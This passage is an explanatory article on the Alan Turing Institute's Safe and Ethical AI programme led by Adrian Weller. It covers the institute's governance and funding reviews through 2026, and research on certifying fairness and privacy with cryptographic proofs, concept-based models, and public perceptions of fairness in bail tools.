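# Adrian Weller's Safe and Ethical AI programme at the Alan Turing Institute

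## The programme, its staff and the institute's restructuring

Safe and Ethical AI is a research programme at the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers study machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from examples, and look for ways to make these programs fair, explainable, private and robust. Adrian Weller, Director of Research in Machine Learning at the University of Cambridge, leads the programme.

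The Alan Turing Institute has its headquarters in the British Library in London. According to its strategy document *Turing 2.0* (2023), it began in 2015 as a joint venture between five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), each of which gave it a five-year grant. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. The institute's original remit was data science, and AI was added later. It is legally an independent charity but depends largely on public money, which is why ministers and funders were so involved in its later troubles.

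### Weller's career and titles

Weller held senior positions in finance before he turned to research. One of his early subjects was the graphical model, a network in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and each link for a direct dependence between two of them. A doctor's network might link diseases to symptoms. Finding the probability of a disease from the symptoms in principle requires adding up a term for every combination of the other unknowns, and 50 yes-or-no unknowns have more than a thousand trillion combinations. Researchers therefore use approximations and try to prove when these give the exact answer. Weller's personal page, *Adrian Weller*, lists a 2019 paper on this question, and the Turing programme also favours methods with guarantees.

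Weller's titles at the institute changed, and the dates are approximate. Two undated Cambridge profiles, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Programme Director for Artificial Intelligence (AI), Alan Turing Institute* and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Adrian Weller*, give his earlier titles as Programme Director for AI and Turing Fellow leading the work on safe and ethical AI. The Leverhulme profile also lists him as a member of a UNESCO expert group that dates from 2020, so he probably still directed the AI programme in 2020 or later. By 2023 he had appeared at a Turing workshop as Programme Director of Safe and Ethical AI. In July 2026 he described himself as head of Safe and Ethical AI and a former Programme Director for AI.

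Weller's title of Turing Fellow is easy to confuse with his Turing AI Fellowship. A Turing Fellow is usually a university academic appointed by the institute. The Jean Golding Institute, a data science institute at the University of Bristol, ran a series of interviews with Bristol academics who had become Turing Fellows. A Turing AI Fellowship is a government-backed research award. The government's page *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* describes a £46 million scheme to keep AI researchers in the UK and attract others, delivered jointly by UKRI, the government's Office for AI and the Turing. Weller holds one of the fifteen five-year "Acceleration" awards for mid-career researchers that UKRI announced in November 2020. His project is called Trustworthy Machine Learning, and the government lists him under the University of Cambridge, so a paper that acknowledges his Turing AI Fellowship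 need not come from the Turing programme. UKRI announced 20 new Turing AI Fellows in autumn 2026.

### Seven themes

The clearest statement of what the programme was for is a job advertisement. In June 2019 the Alan Turing Institute sought up to three full-time research fellows in Safe and Ethical AI, to work on one or more of seven themes:

- Fairness: measuring and reducing inappropriate bias against particular groups of people.
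- Transparency, or interpretability: understanding how an algorithmic system reaches its results, with real uses in view.
- Privacy: getting the benefit of shared data while protecting the people in it. One method is differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that nobody can tell much about any one person from the result. Another is secure multi-party computation, a way for several parties to compute a joint result without showing one another their data.
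- Security: using AI in ordinary cybersecurity, and defending AI against attacks of its own such as data poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading examples in the material from which a system learns.
- Robustness: keeping performance reliably good, within measurable bounds, in settings unlike those of training.
- Resilience: keeping a system going when part of it fails.
- Control: preventing unintended behaviour as systems grow more autonomous.

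The institute wanted "rigorous, quantifiable and verifiable guarantees" in these areas, and named causal reasoning and the modelling of uncertainty as possible approaches. It also mentioned one topic closer to social science: how far AI systems influence people and how users might keep control of that influence. Fellows were to deal with lawyers, policy makers, companies and the public, but the institute expected their main contributions to be technical. Candidates needed a doctorate in machine learning or an equivalent publication record. The pay was £45,000 to £50,000 a year on a three-year contract that could be extended by two years.

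### What a fairness researcher measures

Explaining fairness, the first item on the list, requires a few terms. A bank might build a model to decide who gets a loan. In a simple case, the model is a formula that multiplies each fact about an applicant, such as income or debt, by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts anyone whose total passes a threshold. The bank trains the model by adjusting the weights until its predictions fit the record of who repaid past loans. A large neural network has billions of weights and a more complicated formula, but its developers train it on the same principle.

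Now let 100 people apply from each of two groups, A and B, that differ in a sensitive attribute: a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not unfairly depend. The model accepts 45 people from group A and 30 from group B. Group fairness is the requirement that some measured rate be similar across groups. If the bank measures acceptance, the requirement is

P(accepted | group A) = P(accepted | group B)

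and the model misses it by 15 percentage points, 45% against 30%. Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data may not help, because other facts, a postcode for instance, can stand in for it.

Whether the model counts as fair depends on which rate is compared. Suppose that 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B would repay a loan, and that the model accepts 42 and 28 of them. It then accepts 70% of repayers in each group, so it passes a fairness test based on repayers but fails the one based on overall acceptance rates. The bank could equalise the acceptance rates by accepting 15 more people from group B, but if even one of them would repay, the share of repayers accepted in that group would rise above 70% and no longer match group A's. An algorithm can enforce either requirement, but which one the bank should choose is a question of law and ethics as much as statistics.

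### Staff

The programme appears to have been small. The organisers' list for the 2023 workshop *Privacy and Fairness in AI for Health* includes Weller as Programme Director and four other people under Safe and Ethical AI: Carolyn Ashurst, a senior research associate; Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, a research associate; Sina Sajadmanesh, a visiting doctoral student; and Ruth Drysdale, the programme manager. The list covers only the organisers of one event, so the programme may have had other members.

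At that workshop, Shamsabadi and Ashurst each chaired a discussion on a subject they have written about with Weller. Shamsabadi's was on privacy, and he and Weller have written on cryptographic proofs that a model's training was fair or private. Ashurst's was on fairness, and she and Weller surveyed ways to pursue fairness when nobody has recorded the sensitive attribute. She also worked with him on criminal justice data and on press coverage of predictive policing.

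It is harder to establish who has left the programme, because no list of its former members has been found. Weller publishes a list for his Cambridge group, which includes Umang Bhatt and Miri Zilka in faculty posts at Cambridge, Katie Collins at MIT and Vihari Piratla at Google DeepMind. All four wrote papers with him on the Turing programme's subjects, but that doesn't mean the programme employed them. Co-authorship is also weak evidence of who has stayed or left. Shamsabadi and Weller published together again in 2025, and people who change employers often go on writing with old colleagues.

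### The Public Policy Programme

The Turing had a second group working on AI ethics, the Public Policy Programme, and outsiders can easily credit one group with the other's work. The political scientist Helen Margetts led the Public Policy Programme, which began in May 2018. Its members worked with governments on the use of data and AI, through methods that included surveys, ethical analysis and consultation. They wrote mostly for officials, regulators and the general public.

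Its best-known product is David Leslie's 2019 guide, *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, for people who design or use AI in the public sector. Douglas Gurr, the chair of the Turing's board, picked out this line of work as "first-of-its-kind guidance" in his foreword to the institute's 2023 strategy. Later workbooks turned the guide's principles into training material, with exercises for teams of civil servants. The institute also lists guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the programme wrote with the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), and a method, adopted by the Council of Europe in 2024, for assessing the human rights risks of AI systems. The programme has also produced surveys, including one in which 29% of doctors reported using some form of AI in their work.

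Faced with the bank's 15-point gap, an official following the 2019 guide would work out which kind of fairness the service owes its users, record the reasons and make somebody answerable for the choice. A researcher in Safe and Ethical AI would more likely write an algorithm that trains the model to keep the gap within a chosen limit, or a proof that it does. The division between the two programmes' work was never strict. Public Policy researchers also analysed more than 2.3 million tweets for a study of abuse against footballers, and Smera Jayadeva, a research assistant in that programme, spoke on health inequities at the *Privacy and Fairness in AI for Health* workshop.

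### From many programmes to a few missions

Both groups belonged to an institute that repeatedly reorganised. The Alan Turing Institute's *Research programmes showcase* (2020), an invitation to partner universities, set out eight programmes for early 2021, ranging from urban analytics to finance and economics. It included a session for Artificial Intelligence but none for Safe and Ethical AI, which suggests that Weller's work was still part of the general AI programme. The 2019 advertisement also suggests this, since the new fellows were to help advance "the Turing's AI programme".

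The Turing 2.0 strategy of March 2023 centred on three challenges: health, defence and security, and the environment. It also discussed responsible development at length, but as an aim for the whole institute. C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute*, a page from Cambridge's centre for data-driven research, describes fundamental work in data science and AI as supporting the three challenges. In February 2024 the institute appointed four directors of science and innovation to carry out the strategy, including Tim Watson, whose appointment Loughborough University reported in *Loughborough Professor of Cyber Security appointed*.

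An independent panel under Nick Jennings reviewed the institute for its funder, EPSRC, from May to December 2023. In EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), the panel found clear value in the first five years and recommended that public funding continue, with at least £15 million a year for core costs. It attached four conditions: a new governance structure, clarity about what Turing 2.0 would do and achieve, a business plan, and a five-year financial plan. It also made serious criticisms: the founding universities had too much weight on the board, some researchers elsewhere felt shut out, and financial oversight could not show how the institute spent all its public money. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) took its headline from these criticisms. Jean Innes, the chief executive since 2023, replied that the institute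 had already rewritten its constitutional documents.

The review panel listed "verifying fairness in AI models" among its examples of internationally leading research. That describes work Weller and his colleagues did, though the panel named neither him nor the programme. Parts of the AI community also told the panel that a single university could have carried out the Turing's research programmes, while others told it the opposite. Safe and Ethical AI is open to that criticism because its head also runs a Cambridge research group that works on many of the same topics.

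The government awarded the Turing £100 million in 2024. In *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*, UKRI, the funder, tied the money to the challenges but added a commitment to fundamental research and to "a fair digital society". The institute then opened a staff consultation aimed at focusing on fewer projects. In September 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked about the possible closure of the Public Policy Programme, since both its co-directors had left. Lord Vallance, a minister, neither confirmed nor denied a closure in his reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). He said that the Turing was independent and was handling the consultation itself.

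In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's board to propose a shift towards national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology the UK controls for itself. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called the same month for the Turing to be taken apart and rebuilt. Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw funding, and whistle-blowers complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, that the leadership had misused public funds. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports both claims as allegations. It also reports that Innes and Gurr then agreed, on 15 August, to do more defence work while keeping high-impact projects in health and the environment.

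Innes announced her resignation on 4 September. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reports her own reason, that it was the right time for new leadership, while The Guardian's *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns* (2025) puts more weight on a staff revolt and the government's demand for a change of direction. In October the institute launched a new science programme, which Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, called a major strategic shift, although the programme kept the three areas from 2023.

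That did not satisfy the funder. In April 2026 a midterm review, summarised in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel found evidence of scientific excellence, but it recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and wanted outside scientific scrutiny restored. UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would examine. On 11 May HMGCC, a government centre that engineers national security technology, announced that its chief executive, George Williamson, had left to join the Turing. He is presumably the incoming chief executive UKRI mentioned in April.

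The latest review was more favourable. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026), published on 30 November, reports that reviewers found "positive progress" and considered the institute to be on the right trajectory. The timing fits the assessment that UKRI had promised. The finding on value for money applies to the institute as a whole and doesn't show how any single small programme fared.

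### One mission or several

Lord Vallance argued for the government in another written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), that the Turing had spread itself over a broad portfolio and that a focused institute building on its existing strengths would give the public better value for money. The 2024 review supplies a better argument, which is that a national institute is justified by doing what universities cannot easily do alone. Security work plausibly qualifies, because it depends on trusted relations with defence and intelligence agencies that the Turing already has. A spokesperson for the technology department also told Packer, in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, that an institute so reliant on public funding should expect the government to have some say in its future.

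A Turing employee who had consulted colleagues told Packer that a single focus was "too narrow", because AI's value lies in its use across many fields and a national institute should work at that scale. The peer who asked about the Public Policy Programme raised a related worry about how a closure would affect the institute's charitable mission. Innes and Gurr pointed out in their reply to Kyle that philanthropic and private funders had paid for some of the health and environment work.

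The employee is right that AI research should be broad, but a country can achieve that by spreading the work over many institutions. To defend breadth within the Turing, the critics need examples of civilian work that would not happen elsewhere. Public-sector guidance issued under a national institute's name may be one. Technical research on fairness is a weaker example, since Weller and his co-authors have done much of it from universities. The themes of security, robustness and control could fit easily within a defence mission.

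### What became of Safe and Ethical AI

None of this shows what happened to the programme. In 2026 the research menu on the Alan Turing Institute's website listed Defence and National Security, Environment and Sustainability, Health, and Fundamental Research, followed by a link to "Other research programmes". The menu did not list Safe and Ethical AI, which could have come under Fundamental Research, "Other research programmes", or neither.

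Weller described himself as the programme's head in July 2026, which is the best evidence that it still existed, at least as a title. CHIA's *Adrian Weller*, an undated profile from another Cambridge centre, repeats his wording, so it isn't independent evidence. Weller also lists a joint Turing event on AI and journalism in 2025 and a steady run of papers into 2026, but his Cambridge group could have produced those papers without any Turing post.

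The programme's status at the end of 2026 is unknown. No public document has been found that gives its budget, number of posts or current projects, or that announces its closure. Departures would not by themselves show that the programme had been cut, because a fellow who started in autumn 2019 and received the full extension would have reached the end of the contract in autumn 2024 anyway.

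## Algorithms and proofs for fair and explainable models

The bank in the earlier example has to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can find the 15-point gap between groups A and B. Many firms don't have this information. They may never have asked for it, customers may not want to give it, and data protection law limits what firms may do with it. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit wrote in *Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (2023) that many methods for detecting and reducing bias need data on characteristics such as age, sex and race.

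Under the law, a bank commits direct discrimination if it treats applicants differently because of their race. It can avoid this by never looking at race, but then it can't check whether its rules happen to hurt one racial group without good reason, which may be indirect discrimination.

### Blind Justice

*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), which Weller co-authored, proposed that a firm and a regulator use secure multi-party computation to compute with the sensitive attribute while neither can read it. The method starts with secret sharing. The Turing funded part of the work, a year before it advertised for fellows in Safe and Ethical AI.

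Suppose that arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 99 + 1 = 0, and write 1 for membership of group B and 0 for group A. Each applicant's browser picks a random number from 0 to 99 and sends it to the regulator. It then subtracts that number from the applicant's 0 or 1 and sends the result to the bank. Five accepted applicants might produce these shares:

| Accepted applicant | In group B? | Regulator's share | Bank's share |
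|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 37 |
| 5 | 0 | 91 | 9 |
| Total, wrapping at 100 | 3 | 79 | 24 |

The bank and the regulator each add up their own column and exchange only the totals. 79 + 24 is 103, which wraps around at 100 to give 3, so three of the five belong to group B. The bank learns nothing from its share of 64 for the first applicant, because that share could have come from a 1 (with random number 37) or a 0 (with 36), and the two are equally likely. The same sum over all applicants gives the size of each group, and hence the acceptance rates. A total can still reveal which group individuals belong to. If it had been 5, both sides would know that all five belong to group B.

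Kilbertus and colleagues use numbers that wrap at 2⁶⁴, and they run whole programs on the shares, so the bank's model stays hidden from the regulator too. To certify a model, applicants send ordinary data such as income to the regulator, and shares of the sensitive attribute to both the regulator and the bank. The two run the fairness test jointly and learn only whether the model passes. The regulator also receives a hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if the bank alters a weight but doesn't reveal the weights.

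When a fair model is being trained, applicants send their ordinary data to the bank, and the bank and the regulator adjust the weights together under a fairness constraint. Later, an applicant who suspects that the bank has swapped the certified model for another can challenge a decision. The two sides then recompute the fingerprint and the decision, and a mismatch exposes the swap. A swap goes undetected if no applicant challenges a decision.

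The fairness target is the p% rule: the lower group's acceptance rate must be at least p% of the higher group's. The bank's 30% against 45% is a ratio of 67%, which passes at p = 60 and fails at p = 80. Because that ratio is awkward to optimise, training uses a stand-in:

|(1/n) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ| ≤ c

Here n is the number of applicants, zᵢ is applicant i's group (0 or 1), z̄ is the average of the zᵢ, sᵢ is applicant i's score before the bank applies its threshold, and c is the permitted slack. The left side is near zero when scores neither rise nor fall with group membership.

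Kilbertus and colleagues timed the method on a laptop, with ten passes through the data for training:

| Dataset | Training examples | Certification | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 512 | 0.25 s | 1 min |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,096 | 0.29 s | 7 min |
| Adult (income) | 16,384 | 0.80 s | 43 min |
| Bank marketing | 32,768 | 0.83 s | 51 min |
| New York police stops, 2012 | 65,536 | 0.77 s | 111 min |

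These times exclude some one-off preparation, and training without encryption is at least thousands of times faster. Accuracy suffered less than speed. On these datasets and a synthetic one, the best of three training techniques stayed within 4% of a standard fairness method that reads the attributes openly. COMPAS was difficult because it has seven sensitive attributes, one with only ten positive cases. As the constraint tightened, the model tended to predict "no" for everybody, which treats all groups equally but makes the predictions useless.

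The models were logistic regressions, which are weighted sums like the bank's formula and much simpler than a large neural network. The privacy guarantee also assumes that the bank and the regulator follow the protocol and don't pool their shares, since adding the two together would reveal an applicant's group.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of fair training

*Blind Justice* needs a regulator who takes part in the computation. *Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), which Weller also co-authored, deals with a company that holds the sensitive attributes but won't show its data or its model to an auditor. Shamsabadi and colleagues certify the training using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If an auditor tested the finished model instead, the result may depend heavily on the test cases, and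 somebody may have to hand over confidential material.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind auditor holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and a company employee says whether she swapped them. An employee who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, so 20 right answers in a row would happen by luck about once in a million tries. The auditor becomes convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

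Using cryptography, a company can first give an auditor a code that commits it to its data and model without revealing either. The company then proves that it produced that model from that data using an agreed fair algorithm.

The model in *Confidential-PROFITT* is a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "Is income above £30,000?" that ends in a prediction. Ordinary training picks the question that best separates borrowers who repay from those who default at each point in the tree. The fair algorithm also limits how much the answer to each question may reveal about the applicant's group.

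If 50 applicants from each group reach some point in the tree, an applicant there is equally likely to belong to either group, which is one bit of uncertainty. A question about postcode might send 40 people from group A and 10 from group B one way, and the rest the other way. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the question reveals 0.28 bits about the group. A question about debt that splits the groups 26 to 24 reveals about 0.001 bits. Under a limit of 0.05 bits, the algorithm can't use the postcode question, however well postcode predicts repayment, so the fairness limit can reduce accuracy.

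On four datasets, including COMPAS and Adult, a company could certify its tree to an auditor in less than two minutes, whether group fairness meant equal acceptance rates or equal error rates. But the proof establishes only that the company respected the limit at each question. Shamsabadi and colleagues showed in experiments that respecting the limit makes the finished tree fairer.

The Turing presented this work as one of its research highlights of the year. Its *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* (2023) names Shamsabadi as the team's leader and lists the work under "Artificial intelligence", without mentioning Safe and Ethical AI.

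Other researchers have since removed some of the limits. The 2024 paper *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* describes a proof that anyone can check without a live exchange between company and auditor. *ZKBoost* (2026) presents the first zero-knowledge proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

Proofs are much harder for neural networks. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is long, often random, and orders of magnitude more complex than a single prediction, so proving it takes far more computation. In *Confidential-DPproof* (2024), Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that a company had trained an image classifier with differential privacy. The classifier reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its privacy guarantee was strong (ε = 0.55), meaning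 that, apart from a tiny allowance, adding or removing one person's data could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.73. Training with the proof took about 100 hours.

### Treating similar people alike

All the fairness methods so far compare groups. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, worked on individual fairness, the requirement that a model treat similar people similarly. Two applicants who differ only in sex, and in facts that tend to go with sex, should get nearly the same score. For a person x the condition is

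|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ

where f is the model's output and ε is the largest difference allowed. The "fair distance" d is small between people who differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, and δ sets how close two people must be to count as similar.

Earlier researchers tried to prove this for every possible input, including unrealistic ones such as a three-year-old billionaire applying for a small business loan. Training a network with just 32 hidden units (its small calculating elements) could take 12 hours that way. Wicker and colleagues instead limit the average unfairness over the people in a dataset, and over any other population within a chosen distance γ of it. The distance measures how far the data would have to shift to turn one population into the other.

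To get the limit, they draw a box around everyone who counts as similar to x, so that each feature has a lowest and a highest value. They pass these ranges through the network layer by layer and obtain a range that contains the output for everyone in the box. Its width is an upper limit on the unfairness to x, and computing it takes about as long as making two predictions. An optimiser then searches for the most harmful way to spread a total shift of γ over the dataset.

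This let them train networks of up to 4,096 hidden units in under an hour on a laptop. On US census data, a network that predicted income without seeing gender was right 82.0% of the time, but its certified unfairness was 1.000, the worst possible value. The strictest fair training cut certified unfairness to 0.042 but also lowered accuracy to 72.5%. A milder version, which protected only the people in the data and made no allowance for a shift, lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points across three tasks. Wicker and colleagues also trained models on Californians and compared their limits with the models' behaviour in other states. The upper limits were conservative but reasonably close.

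The certificate means little if the fair distance and γ are poorly chosen. It also limits an average, so one person can fare much worse. Sampling adds further error. By the paper's formula, sampling 1,000 people, as the tests did, gives the limit to within about 0.043 with 95% confidence, and that margin is as large as the best income result. The limits also loosen as networks grow, and Wicker and colleagues acknowledged that their networks were smaller than those a firm might deploy. Wicker gave the Turing as his only affiliation, which makes this one of the papers most clearly tied to the institute.

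### Doing without demographic data

A firm with no demographic records can protect the data while collecting it, as in *Blind Justice*, or try to do without it. Ashurst and Weller's 2023 survey, *Fairness Without Demographic Data*, sets out the choices. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) lists several ways to measure disparities: asking people for the demographic attribute, inferring it from observable characteristics, using signals that correlate with it, joining the data to another dataset that records it, or searching for clusters of people whom the system treats differently. If a firm knows the attribute for some customers, it can use those customers' data to enforce group fairness over the rest. *A survey on fairness without demographics* covers this approach.

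Inferring people's groups is easy, but it tends to understate the gap between them. Suppose that software guesses each applicant's group and is wrong for 20% of the people it puts in either group. Those it labels A are then 80% from A and 20% from B, and their acceptance rate is 42%, compared with 33% for those it labels B. The bank's 15-point gap appears as 9 points. Secret sharing would give the correct figure, provided that people agree to state their group and do so truthfully, which cryptography can't ensure. It is the better method if a bank can persuade its customers to answer; otherwise, a biased estimate is still better than none. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) still describes work on incomplete demographic data as an emerging area.

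### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one measure of fairness, and a model like the bank's can pass on one measure and fail on another. Using a stand-in for the measure makes this worse. In *Blind Justice*, one of the rejected training techniques satisfied the formal constraint by shrinking all the model's weights. This reduces every score, and therefore the left side of the formula, but doesn't necessarily change who gets a loan.

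A certificate also applies only to particular data. *Confidential-PROFITT* starts from the company's own training data, and the auditor can't see whether the company has been honest about those data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) found that many published schemes, including *Confidential-PROFITT*, could let a dishonest company pass the audit with a model that behaves badly in use. They stress that the cryptography itself isn't broken, and they propose testing the model on fresh data independent of both the model and its training data.

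Researchers had already begun to check fairness in conditions closer to real use. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2025) describes a way to certify group fairness on the data a running service receives from its customers. *AudiFair* (2026) proposes a cryptographic fairness audit that keeps the model secret and accounts for ways to cheat that some earlier schemes missed. The 2023 certificate now looks useful mainly for an honest company that wants to prove it followed a fair procedure, and it is weak protection against a company that wants to cheat.

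### Concept-based models

Weller and his co-authors also worked on explaining decisions to the people affected, such as rejected applicants, which these certificates do not do. They did this partly through concept-based models, which first predict features people can name and then use them to reach an answer. The basic design is the concept bottleneck model. Given a photograph of a bird, one part of the network estimates the probability of each concept, such as "black beak" or "large", and a second part names the species from those probabilities alone. Users can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong. For example, if the model has labelled a black bird medium-sized and a birdwatcher corrects that to large, the answer may change from crow to raven.

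The drawback is lower accuracy, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything needed for the answer. Adding unlabelled numbers alongside the concepts restores accuracy, but the second part of the model can then compute the answer from those numbers, so intervening to correct a concept has little effect.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced the single probability for each concept with a vector, a list of numbers that can hold more information. The network produces two vectors per concept, one for "present" (c⁺) and one for "absent" (c⁻), and mixes them by the predicted probability p that the concept is present:

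c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

With c⁺ = (4, 1), c⁻ = (0, 3) and p = 0.1, the mixture is (0.4, 2.8). If a person then says that the concept is present, p becomes 1 and the second part of the network receives (4, 1). To prepare the model for such interventions, training randomly replaces each concept's predicted value with its true value, with 25% probability.

On a synthetic task whose labelled concepts didn't determine the answer, models with concept vectors were up to 45 percentage points more accurate than models with one number per concept. On photographs of celebrities, with six labelled concepts and 256 possible classes, the new model was also about 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network without concepts. Correcting the model's concepts improved its answers. A few wrong corrections did little harm, but accuracy fell as their number grew. The corrections came from the datasets'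 labels rather than from people, who are less reliable. Most of the twelve authors had no link to the Turing, so the work is better credited to Weller and his co-authors than to the programme.

The extra accuracy makes the explanations harder to trust. In the bird experiments, the vectors for "has white wings" also clustered by species, so they held information about the species beyond wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this information makes the model robust to wrong corrections. But a user who reads "white wings: 90%" sees only part of what the model used.

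*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), by Margeloiu, Weller and colleagues, had already raised a related doubt. It examined which parts of an image influenced each predicted concept and found that they didn't correspond to anything meaningful, as they would if a model judged wing colour from the wings. A model can get a concept right for the wrong reason, for instance by relying on another feature that birds with white wings usually have. The 2022 paper showed that concept vectors align well with the correct labels, which doesn't answer this objection.

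*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) improved the interventions. A busy expert will correct only a few concepts, so the choice of concepts matters, but training with randomly chosen corrections does not account for this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Collins and colleagues therefore trained the model together with a policy that picks the concepts most worth asking about. They found that corrections then raised accuracy more than in earlier concept-based models.

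### Private predictions and false uncertainty

*Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, a 2025 paper by Weller with Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, deals with models that add noise to each answer to protect the privacy of people in the training data. The noise must be large enough to mask the biggest change that one person's data could make to the answer. Basing it on the worst case across all possible datasets makes the answers much less useful. The paper instead computes a guaranteed limit on that change for the actual dataset, using ranges much like those in the 2023 work on individual fairness. This limit can be far tighter, which allows less noise.

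The other 2025 paper, *Confidential Guardian*, is about models that decline to answer when they are unsure. This is normally a sensible precaution, but Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues warn that a dishonest institution could abuse it to deny people a service and blame the model's uncertainty. They propose cryptographic checks that the uncertainty is genuine. A fairness test that counted only the model's yes and no answers would miss such refusals.

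## Experiments with people and studies of police and court data

The fairness algorithms described so far enforce a definition of fairness that someone else has chosen, and the tests of concept-based models assumed that the person correcting the model knew the answer. Weller and his co-authors examined both issues by surveying and testing people, mostly online. They also studied the police data used to train many criminal justice models.

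### Which facts people think a court may use

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues surveyed 576 people in the US about COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used it when deciding on bail. Participants saw ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects, each with a sample question, and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using each kind was fair.

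Of the participants, 380 came from a survey firm and roughly matched the US population. The other 196 were experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. The two samples ranked the ten inputs similarly. The Mechanical Turk workers gave these ratings:

| Information about the defendant | Average rating | Rated it fair (5 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% |
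| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% |
| Stability of job and housing | 4.49 | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 3.14 | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% |
| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% |
| Education and school behaviour | 2.70 | 21% |

More than half of these workers rated five of the ten inputs unfair. The inputs don't include race or sex, so a test that only compares groups would miss many of the workers' objections.

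Participants also rated each input on eight properties, such as its relevance, its reliability, and whether a person can choose to change it. A single formula using those ratings predicted 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' verdicts of fair or unfair. Relevance mattered most, with each extra point multiplying the odds of a "fair" verdict by about 2.5. The two properties most closely tied to discrimination had no statistically significant effect. People disagreed widely about the properties, especially those involving cause and effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people reason about fairness in much the same way and disagree mainly about facts, which better data might settle.

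That may be too optimistic. Somebody who dislikes being judged on school grades may call them irrelevant for that reason, and the survey can't show which opinion came first. The researchers found that asking about fairness hardly changed the ratings of the properties, but participants may have judged fairness without being asked to.

*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 329 US residents on the fairness of using eight inputs, including age, gender and race, in bail decisions. Average fairness ratings rose by 0.24 points with each step from very liberal to very conservative on a five-level scale, or about one point between the extremes. People with different politics still ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

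Participants who had attended a bail hearing gave lower ratings to some inputs than other participants did, by 0.8 points for the use of juvenile felonies and 0.7 points for juvenile misdemeanours. Only about 48 people had attended a hearing, and they may have held these views before attending. The sample was also more liberal than the country and had twice its share of graduates.

Surveys like these can't settle what is fair. If people judge fairness largely by relevance, a majority that is wrong about relevance will also misjudge fairness. Few people have been through a bail hearing, so a vote would give them little weight. The evidence also comes mostly from the US, where 23 of the 39 studies reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) took place.

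Courts can still use surveys to anticipate public objections to a tool and to identify the factual dispute behind them. The 2022 paper recommends that oversight boards include people with different politics and people with direct experience of the decision. This is a reasonable use of its results because it treats public opinion as one source of advice.

### When the person correcting a model is unsure

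Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had taken their corrections to concept-based models from existing labels, but a real birdwatcher may see only part of a bird and be unsure of its features. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, therefore asked 89 online workers to label 28 features on each of two bird photographs, which gave 4,984 answers. Workers could split an answer between several options, such as 70% brown and 30% grey.

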